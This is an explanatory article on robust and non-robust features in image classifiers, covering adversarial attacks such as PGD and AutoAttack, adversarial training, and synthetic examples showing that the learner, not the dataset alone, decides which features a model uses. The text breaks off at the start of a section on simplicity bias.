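# Robust and non-robust features in image classifiers: why the task does not fix which features a model uses

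## Features, perturbations and the two kinds of accuracy

Robust and non-robust features are two kinds of signal that an image classifier can use to tell classes of picture apart. Both predict the correct label in an unaltered picture. When someone deliberately makes a small change to the picture, a robust feature still predicts that label, while a non-robust feature stops predicting it or points to a wrong class. The distinction comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but a classifier gives the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the distinction the form that most later work uses. They argued that classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on signals that are predictive but fragile.

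### The classifier and standard training

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a class such as "dog" or "truck". The classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, which process the image through a series of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. The final step is a linear classifier, and the layer just before it is called the representation layer. For each class, the linear classifier multiplies each number in the representation layer by a weight and adds the products to get a score. It then picks the class with the highest score. Information from the image can affect this decision only through the representation layer, so researchers usually look for features there.

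Standard training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. With $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that the images come from, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[L(\theta,x,y)].$$

In practice, the average over a training set replaces the expectation. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Ilyas and colleagues reached 95.25% on CIFAR-10 with standard training of a ResNet-50, a common network design.

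### Budgets and norms

An attacker makes an adversarial example by taking an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly and adding a perturbation $\delta$ that changes the predicted class. The size of the perturbation must stay within a budget $\varepsilon$, which is meaningful only when the norm used to measure size is specified. The two most common norms are $\ell_\infty$, the largest absolute change to any single value in the image, and $\ell_2$, the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

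Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by at most eight levels, so a value of 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128.

Each kind of budget allows some changes that the other forbids. The handwritten digits in MNIST, an older test collection, are images of 784 values. For an image of this size, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows the attacker to change one pixel by half its full range, about 127 levels, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 forbids. The $\ell_\infty$ budget allows the attacker to change all 784 values by eight levels at once, which the $\ell_2$ budget forbids because the change has an $\ell_2$ length of about 0.88.

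Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each one. For the network with 95.25% standard accuracy, Ilyas and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 4.49% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, and 0.0% at 0.5.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by searching for perturbations that cause misclassification. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) advocated in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD works as follows.

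1. Start at the image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker in which direction to move each value to make the loss grow.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the budget, or the valid range of pixel values, back to the nearest allowed value.
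5. Repeat from step 2.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

An attacker who wants a particular wrong class lowers the loss for that class instead.

Measured robust accuracy depends on how hard the attacker searches. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it had 87.3% standard accuracy. At a budget of eight levels, its accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. A search can miss adversarial examples that exist, so these three figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

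The bound can be very loose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but brings the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust.

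Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 35.82% against Square Attack, but 0.00% against the full set. The paper that proposed the defence had reported 31.4%. Croce and Hein tested 49 models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They recommend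 AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result for each entry, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training objective. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations,

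$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Each update runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights on the perturbed images as if they were normal training data. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of two levels each, within a budget of eight levels. A theorem about smooth functions justifies taking the outer gradient at the worst perturbation. Neural networks do not meet its conditions exactly, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. If that loss came close to zero, hardly any perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ could fool the network, though perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$ could still fool it.

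### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution. A classifier computes a weighted sum of features and outputs its sign.

A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the correct label:

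$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[y\cdot f(x)] \ge \rho.$$

For a feature that returns only +1 or −1, $\rho$ is the fraction of images on which the feature agrees with the label minus the fraction on which it disagrees. A feature that agrees with the label on 75% of images has $\rho = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$.

A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

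$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations of $x$. The infimum is inside the average because the attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image.

A *useful, non-robust feature* satisfies the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$. It predicts the label on unmodified images, but an attacker within the budget can reverse the correlation. Robustness here depends only on the sign of the worst-case correlation, so a feature whose correlation an attacker can lower from 0.5 to 0.01, but no further, still counts as robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) extends the definitions to many classes by letting a feature return one number per class and using the number for the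 correct class.

Robustness in this sense depends on $\Delta$, as a linear feature $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ shows. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the worst perturbation lowers the feature's correlation by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ under an $\ell_2$ budget. Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.5. The first uses a single pixel with weight 4, and the second uses all 784 pixels with equal small weights that sum to 40.

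| Feature | Unmodified images | Worst case, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | Worst case, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, weight 4 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.50 |
| 784 pixels, weights summing to 40 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.14 |

The single-pixel feature is robust under the first budget and non-robust under the second, and the reverse is true of the spread-out feature. Robustness also depends on the size of the budget. Under $\ell_\infty$, the spread-out feature is robust at 3/255 and non-robust at 4/255. A claim that a feature is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the norm and the budget.

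Usefulness is an average over a distribution, so a feature with a usefulness of 0.5 may be wrong on a quarter of the images, and it may be useless on photographs from another source. Non-robust features can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard models there.

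The definitions are also looser than the intuition behind them. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adding a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one can produce a sum that counts as useful and non-robust, although nothing fragile in the image predicts the label. They rely on their experiments to rule out such cases, arguing that a classifier that had learned only from such sums would not have worked on ordinary test images.

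### Three meanings of "feature"

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is a function that a model computes. Other authors use the word for something in the image. *Natural Jammers*, for example, describes non-robust features as predictive "patterns". Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish the two. They define a feature as one unit of the representation layer and a pattern as a set of images that share something, such as containing a stop sign. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, use a third meaning, in which a feature is a filter that takes an image and returns another that keeps only, say, the edges, textures or colours. They judge a feature's usefulness by training a network on the filtered images and measuring how well a linear classifier does on the resulting representation. A feature's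 measured usefulness can therefore change with the training method.

Much of the disagreement over "removing" non-robust features from a dataset is easier to follow if "feature" means a function of the image and "pattern" means what is in the image. In a photograph of a cat, one unit might respond to the whole head, including the whiskers, and another to the faint contrast between the whiskers and the fur behind them. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight levels can erase that contrast but cannot redraw the head. The first unit may well be robust and the second non-robust, even though both respond to the whiskers. Calling the whiskers "a non-robust feature" would then be correct for the second unit but not the first, and painting them out to remove a non-robust feature would also remove part of what the robust unit responds to. An edge filter turns the photograph into a line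 drawing that contains both the head and the whiskers, and whether that drawing is useful or robust depends on what a network learns from it.

### Explanations before 2019

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples for every deep network they studied and described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. Adversarial examples made for one small MNIST network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with different layer sizes, while larger random noise caused no errors. A relatively large fraction of adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on separate images. These results counted against an early suspicion that adversarial examples come from overfitting, the tendency of a network to learn accidents of its particular training set. Tanay and Griffin (2016) nevertheless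 returned to overfitting in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. As Ilyas and colleagues summarise their proposal, the class boundary extends beyond the region of the data and runs close to it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to local linearity instead. If a model computes $w\cdot x$, the perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the result by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ the average size of a weight. This increase grows with $n$ even though each input value changes by at most $\varepsilon$. With 784 values and a budget of 8/255, it is about 25 times the average weight. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. The success of their one-step attack supported this explanation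 but did not prove it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found marked non-linearity even within small perturbations, with more of it in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

The third account attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a synthetic dataset and proved that, for any model with a given error rate, the average distance from a data point to the nearest mistake cannot exceed a certain limit. The argument is weaker for photographs because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets.

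These accounts treat adversarial examples largely as a by-product of geometry or of imperfect learning. Ilyas and colleagues attributed them to the data, which contains fragile signals that predict the label and that nothing in standard training discourages a model from using. They did not claim that this explains every adversarial example. Given a distribution and a perturbation budget, their definitions determine which functions are useful and which are robust, but not which of the useful functions a trained network will compute. On CIFAR-10, standard training gave 95.25% standard accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training on the same images gave 90.83% and 70.90%. Does the dataset determine which features a model uses, or only supply the candidates?

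## How one dataset allows several accurate classifiers

The dataset only supplies candidate features and doesn't determine which ones a classifier uses. Small synthetic datasets show this best because a few lines of arithmetic give a classifier's exact standard and robust accuracy, with no need to search for attacks.

### One strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem with one fairly reliable measurement and many unreliable ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate agrees with the label with probability $p$, and each of the other $d$ coordinates is a normal random number whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

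$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

Take $p=0.95$, $d=100$ and $\eta=0.3$. A classifier that outputs the sign of $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak coordinate is right only $\Phi(0.3)=61.8\%$ of the time, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Averaging all 100 weak coordinates works much better. The average still has mean $0.3y$, but its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the accuracy is

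$$\Phi(0.3/0.1)=\Phi(3)=99.87\%.$$

If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.6, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, subtracting $0.6y$ from each weak coordinate moves the mean of their average from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3)=0.13\%$. The same attack can move the strong coordinate from ±1 to ±0.4 but can't change its sign, so the classifier based on $x_1$ stays 95% accurate.

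By the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, the average is a more useful feature than the strong coordinate. Scaled to variance 1, the average has a usefulness of $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2+0.1^2}=0.95$, which the attack changes to −0.95. The strong coordinate has a usefulness of $0.95-0.05=0.90$, which the attack lowers to 0.30. A training objective that depends only on usefulness does not favor the strong coordinate.

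The most accurate classifier possible here combines the two by taking the sign of $2.94\,x_1+0.6\,(x_2+\dots+x_{101})$, where the weights come from the log-likelihood ratios $\ln(0.95/0.05)$ and $2\eta$. It has 99.95% standard accuracy but at most 0.6% robust accuracy. Since it is already optimal for this distribution, more training data would not make it robust.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier for this problem faces the same conflict. If its standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

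$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19.

| Standard accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The proof rests on a disguise. When the attacker subtracts $2\eta y$ from the weak coordinates of a +1 example, they have exactly the distribution of weak coordinates in a −1 example. An attacked example whose strong coordinate is right therefore looks just like an unmodified example of the other class whose strong coordinate is wrong. Any classifier that gets the unmodified one right must get the attacked one wrong. Let $e_r$ be the classifier's error rate on unmodified examples where $x_1$ is right, and $e_w$ its error rate where $x_1$ is wrong. Then

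$$\text{standard error}=p\,e_r+(1-p)\,e_w,\qquad \text{accuracy under this attack}=(1-p)\,e_r+p\,e_w.$$

Since $p\ge 0.5$, the second quantity is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the first, which proves the bound. The classifier that uses only $x_1$ has $e_r=0$ and $e_w=1$, so it reaches the bound exactly and scores 95% on both measures.

Tsipras and colleagues proved which of these classifiers training produces when the model is a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises examples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Their theorem requires $p\le 0.975$ and a slightly stronger signal, $\eta\ge 4/\sqrt d$, which is 0.4 for 100 weak coordinates. Minimising the ordinary loss then gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. The weak coordinates are interchangeable, so they all get the same weight, and training only has to divide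 the weight between $x_1$ and their pooled sum. Giving $x_1$ the larger weight results in a loss of at least $(1-p)\times 0.016$, because $x_1$ is wrong in a share $1-p$ of examples. Ignoring $x_1$ keeps the loss below 0.0004. Minimising the adversarial loss instead removes the weak coordinates. Under attack, a weak coordinate with positive weight $w_i$ adds $w_i(\eta-\varepsilon)$ to the score on average, which is negative, so its best weight is zero. The resulting classifier uses only $x_1$ and has accuracy $p$ with or without an attack.

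The conflict also depends on the norm. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.6, an attacker who moves all 100 weak coordinates equally can move each by only 0.06. This lowers the average from 0.3 to 0.24, and accuracy drops only to $\Phi(2.4)=99.2\%$. Against this attacker, the averaging classifier beats the strong coordinate on both measures.

Tsipras and colleagues checked this on real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only faintly correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that grew with the perturbation budget. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels then produced a classifier more robust than the adversarially trained one. Removing pixels worked here because a linear classifier can use a pixel only by multiplying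 its value by a weight, so removing the pixel also removes the feature. A deep network can compute many functions of the same pixels, so the result doesn't necessarily carry over.

### When a robust solution exists and training misses it

With $p=1$, the strong coordinate always matches the label, and the bound no longer limits robust accuracy. In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues give an example with many perfectly accurate classifiers, one of which is also perfectly robust. They state that any standard loss still leads to an accurate but non-robust boundary. Adversarial training finds the robust classifier by making it ignore the coordinate $x_2$, even though $x_2$ predicts the label.

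A noise-free version of the Tsipras model produces the same outcome in numbers. Let $x_1=y$, and let each of the 100 weak coordinates equal $0.3y$. Every example is then $y$ times the same vector $(1,\,0.3,\dots,0.3)$. Gradient descent starting from zero weights can only move the weights along that vector, so it ends with weights proportional to it. Up to scale, the score in favour of the correct class is

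$$1\times 1+100\times 0.3\times 0.3=10.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.6 lowers the score by $0.6\times(1+100\times 0.3)=18.6$, from 10 to −8.6. This classifier has 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A classifier that used only $x_1$ would still have a score of $1-0.6=0.4$ under attack, so its standard and robust accuracy would both be 100%. Low robust accuracy in a trained model is therefore poor evidence that the data allow no robust classifier.

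A trade-off observed in practice does not show that the data impose one. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues found that standard accuracy fell from 92.20% to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% as they raised the $\ell_\infty$ budget in adversarial training from zero to two, four and eight levels. They thought the drop might reflect a conflict between accuracy and robustness inherent in the task. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, suggested instead that robust and accurate classifiers may exist but be more complex than the ones researchers train.

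Nakkiran's simplest construction has $n$ coordinates, each equal to $y$ with probability 0.51 and to $-y$ with probability 0.49, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. With $n=22{,}500$, the sum of the coordinates has mean $0.02n=450$ in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of about 150, so a linear classifier that predicts the sign of the sum is right $\Phi(3)=99.87\%$ of the time. An attacker can shift the sum by $0.5n=11{,}250$, which is enough to flip the sign on almost every input, and Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier can be reliably robust on this data. A nonlinear classifier can first round each coordinate to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer, and then take the sign of the sum. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so this classifier keeps its 99.87% accuracy under attack, and only linear classifiers have to trade accuracy for robustness here.

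Nakkiran acknowledges that rounding works because the clean values are all ±1. Perturbations to photographs can't be removed so easily. He argues more broadly that people seem to classify images robustly, so robust classifiers must exist. Tsipras and colleagues had already considered this argument and noted that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle signals that people ignore. They disagree about whether any classifier could be robust and also match the best standard accuracy on photographs. Synthetic examples can show that each answer is coherent, but not which one is true of photographs.

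### One pattern, two features

In the Tsipras model, the robust and non-robust features come from different coordinates, so deleting the weak coordinates would separate them. Features can't always be separated this way. The next example is derived from the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues and is not a published experiment.

In a simple example, an image has 100 pixels, each equal to $0.1y$ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.03, where $y=\pm1$ is the label. A single pixel is a useful feature because its sign matches the label with probability $\Phi(0.1/0.03)=99.96\%$. It is also non-robust, because an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 can use the whole budget on that pixel and move the mean of $y$ times the pixel value from 0.1 to $0.1-0.5=-0.4$.

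The sum of all 100 pixels, divided by $\sqrt{100}=10$, has mean $100\times 0.1/10=1.0$ in the direction of the label. The noise in the sum has standard deviation $0.03\times\sqrt{100}=0.3$, and dividing by 10 brings it back to 0.03. The attacker does best by taking 0.05 from every pixel, which uses the full budget because $\sqrt{100\times 0.05^2}=0.5$. This lowers the scaled sum by $100\times 0.05/10=0.5$.

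| Feature | Mean towards the label | Mean under attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.1 | −0.4 | 99.96% | about 0% |
| Sum of 100 pixels, divided by 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The images contain one pattern, a slight brightening or darkening of the whole picture. A feature computed from a single pixel is non-robust, but one that pools all the pixels is robust. In the Tsipras model, pooling many small signals produced the fragile feature instead. Much of this difference comes from the norm, since an $\ell_2$ attacker has to divide the perturbation budget among the pixels.

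Different learning algorithms would use different pixels on this data. A decision tree limited to one split would apply a threshold to the single pixel that best separates the training images, and an attacker could fool it on practically every image. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent from zero would use all the pixels and be robust. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of $y\,x_i$, which is 0.1 for every pixel, so the weights grow equally apart from small sampling differences. (For less symmetrical data, theorems about gradient descent identify the solution it approaches.) The two classifiers differ in robustness even though both get unmodified images right almost every time and neither training procedure includes an attacker.

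No edit to this dataset can remove all the non-robust features and keep the robust one. Blanking out the pixel that the tree uses doesn't stop the tree, which can use any of the other 99. Making every pixel uncorrelated with the label would stop it, but would also remove the robust feature, because the sum's correlation with the label is the total of the pixels' contributions.

An edit can still make single pixels less predictive. If extra noise raises each pixel's standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.5, a classifier that uses one pixel is right only $\Phi(0.1/0.5)=57.9\%$ of the time, while one that uses the scaled sum is still right $\Phi(1.0/0.5)=97.7\%$ of the time. Learners that can pool pixels now gain much more accuracy by doing so. A one-split tree can't pool pixels, so it remains just as easy to attack and is now inaccurate as well. Whether robust and non-robust features overlap like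 this in real networks is an empirical question, but the example shows that editing a dataset isn't guaranteed to make every model trained on it robust.

### Patterns that only some models can use

The tree and the linear classifier could both use the pattern in the 100 pixels. Other patterns help one kind of model but are useless to another. The classic example is exclusive or (XOR), where the label depends on whether two inputs match.

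Suppose an image contains two patches, $a$ and $b$, each independently light (+1) or dark (−1) with equal probability. The label is +1 if the patches match and −1 if they differ, so $y=ab$. Neither patch alone predicts the label, because $\mathbb{E}[y\,a]=\mathbb{E}[a^2b]=\mathbb{E}[b]=0$, and the same holds for $b$. Any linear score $s=w_1a+w_2b+c$ therefore has $\mathbb{E}[y\,s]=0$, so no linear function of the patches is a useful feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term.

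A network with two hidden units solves the task completely. One unit computes $\max(0,\,a+b)$ and the other $\max(0,\,-a-b)$. Adding them and subtracting 1 gives

$$f(a,b)=|a+b|-1,$$

which is $2-1=+1$ when the patches match and $0-1=-1$ when they differ. This feature is also robust. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.4 can change $a+b$ by at most 0.8, which leaves $f$ at 0.2 or more for matching patches and at −0.2 or less for differing ones.

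Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence on the model into a definition. They start with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that someone is able or willing to use. Each predictor $f$ assigns probabilities to the labels, either after receiving an input $x$ or with no input, written $\varnothing$. The family must allow its members to ignore the input. The uncertainty that remains about the label is the lowest average loss that any member can achieve, and usable information is the amount by which the input reduces it:

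$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=\underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big]}_{\text{lowest loss without the input}}-\underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]}_{\text{lowest loss with the input}}.$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ equals Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

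For the two patches, mutual information is one bit, since together they determine a label that is otherwise a coin toss. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability. Without the input, the best prediction is 50–50, at a loss of one bit. With the input, the loss is the average of $\log_2(1+e^{-ys})$. This function is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average of $ys$, which is zero. The loss is therefore at least $\log_2 2=1$ bit, and

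$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=1-1=0.$$

If the family contains the two-unit network with its output multiplied by any constant, the loss can be made as close to zero as desired, so the usable information is one bit. A multiplier of 10 already brings the loss below 0.0001 bits. "Worthless to a linear classifier" needs a qualification, because a linear rule with hand-set weights can get three of the four combinations right, for 75% accuracy. Minimising the logistic loss will not find those weights, because its minimum is at zero weights.

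Computation can create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. If a preprocessing step replaces the two patches with their product, logistic regression can use the full bit. Xu and colleagues use encryption as their example. An encrypted message contains everything that the plain text does, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to a network's internal representations, which can encode the label in a form so non-linear that a simple classifier can't recover it. Usable information is also practical to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that, for families of limited complexity, an estimate from samples approaches the true value as the sample grows.

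Usable information is a limited guide to which features a model will use, because it describes the best predictor in a family, and training may not find that predictor. It also doesn't account for attacks. In the 100-pixel example, predictors based on one pixel and predictors based on the sum both have almost a full bit of usable information, but only those based on the sum still work under attack.

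When a dataset contains both an XOR pattern and a simpler fragile signal, the choice of model family can determine robustness. Suppose we add a third coordinate equal to $0.1y$ to the two patches and keep the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4. A linear classifier trained in the standard way will rely on the third coordinate, because it cannot use the robust XOR pattern, and will classify every unmodified image correctly. An attacker can then change that coordinate from $0.1y$ to $-0.3y$, which makes every answer wrong. A neural network can use either signal, and which one it uses depends on how it is trained.

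Nakkiran's second construction takes the same arrangement to an extreme. The label is a function $g$ of $n$ bits, and no algorithm running in less than exponential time can compute it much better than guessing. The input contains the bits and one extra coordinate that encodes the label with magnitude $\varepsilon$. Without an attack, a trivial classifier can read the label from that coordinate and is always correct. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to compute $g$ from the bits. Such a classifier exists but would take exponential time to run. Nakkiran considers a function this hard unlikely to appear in nature. He adds that $g$ could instead be hard only for neural networks of a certain size, which is a more realistic worry.

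Experiments on images also suggest that a feature's usefulness varies with the learner. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features that work well in supervised training, where the model learns from labels, are much less useful in three kinds of self-supervised training: contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues allowed for something similar in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), a reply to critics. They denied having claimed that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset. They wrote that useful non-robust functions may exist in the data without every model learning them, and that perhaps only certain architectures can.

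### Two ways to build a useful non-robust feature

The examples so far assume the definitions of useful and robust features. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) tested those definitions by constructing features to fit them. He used linear features $a^\top x$, scaled to variance 1. Because of the scaling, a feature is fragile when the weights in $a$ are large compared with how much $a^\top x$ varies across the data before scaling.

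Goh plotted usefulness and robustness for the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using the singular vectors of the data as features. These are the directions in which the images vary, ordered from most variation to least. Against an $\ell_2$ attacker, the high-frequency directions were less robust and less useful. None of the directions was clearly both useful and non-robust, so he combined directions to make features that were.

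Goh's first construction is an ensemble. He took every direction below a chosen level of robustness, gave each the sign of its correlation with the label, and added them up. Each direction predicts the label weakly, but together they predict it well and remain fragile. The average of the weak coordinates in the Tsipras model works the same way, and he considers this construction closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

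The second construction is the mixture that Ilyas and colleagues concede their definitions allow, a useful, robust feature plus a fragile, useless one. Suppose that $u=y$ is a clean signal and $v$ is pure noise with standard deviation 0.01, unrelated to the label. Scaling the noise up to variance 1 and combining the two equally gives

$$f=\frac{u+v/0.01}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The usefulness of $f$ is $1/\sqrt 2=0.71$, all of which comes from $u$. An attacker who shifts $v$ by 0.1 changes $f$ by $(0.1/0.01)/\sqrt 2=7.07$, which lowers the correlation to about −6.4, so $f$ is by definition a useful non-robust feature. The same attacker could lower the correlation of $u$ alone only from 1 to 0.9.

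Goh called this a flaw in the definition. The definition tests whether a function predicts the label and whether an attack can reverse that prediction, but not whether the attack changes the predictive part of the function. Ensembles and mixtures explain adversarial examples differently. A model that uses an ensemble is fragile because the data contain fragile predictive signals, whereas one that uses a mixture is fragile because it combines an otherwise robust feature with noise. A better model could drop the noise without losing accuracy.

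In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues argued that their experiments rule such mixtures out. Their argument relies on the shifted-label set, in which each training image has a small adversarial perturbation towards a wrong class and is labelled as that class. Suppose the original model had used only mixtures such as $f$. The attack would have changed the noise $v$ and left $u$ pointing to the original class. In the two-class example, the new label is always $-y$, so a classifier trained on this set would learn that $u$ indicates the opposite class. On ordinary test images, where $v$ is noise again, it would be wrong nearly every time. If the original model had instead used an ensemble, the attack would have moved the predictive signals themselves towards the new label, so what the new classifier learned about them would still hold on ordinary images. The classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues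 trained on the shifted-label set did work on ordinary test images.

Goh had already accepted that this experiment distinguishes the two constructions. It shows that the perturbations as a whole contain signals that predict the label, which refutes the idea that the original network used only mixtures. It cannot show which construction a single feature is, because a network could contain both ensembles and mixtures and still produce the same result. So if an attack can reverse one unit in the representation layer, the unit may respond either to a fragile predictive pattern or to a robust pattern plus noise. Goh described finding a concise definition that separates the two as an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that a more precise definition was an important direction for future work.

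## What decides which features a model learns

When a dataset supports several accurate classifiers, which one training produces depends on the learner, meaning everything besides the data that shapes the trained model. The learner includes the architecture, the training objective, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, and augmentation, the random flips, crops and colour changes that many training procedures apply to images. Chance also affects the result, because training starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order.

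### A preference for simple patterns

Researchers train most image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several patterns predict the label and checked which ones the trained networks used. They measured a pattern's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that pattern alone.

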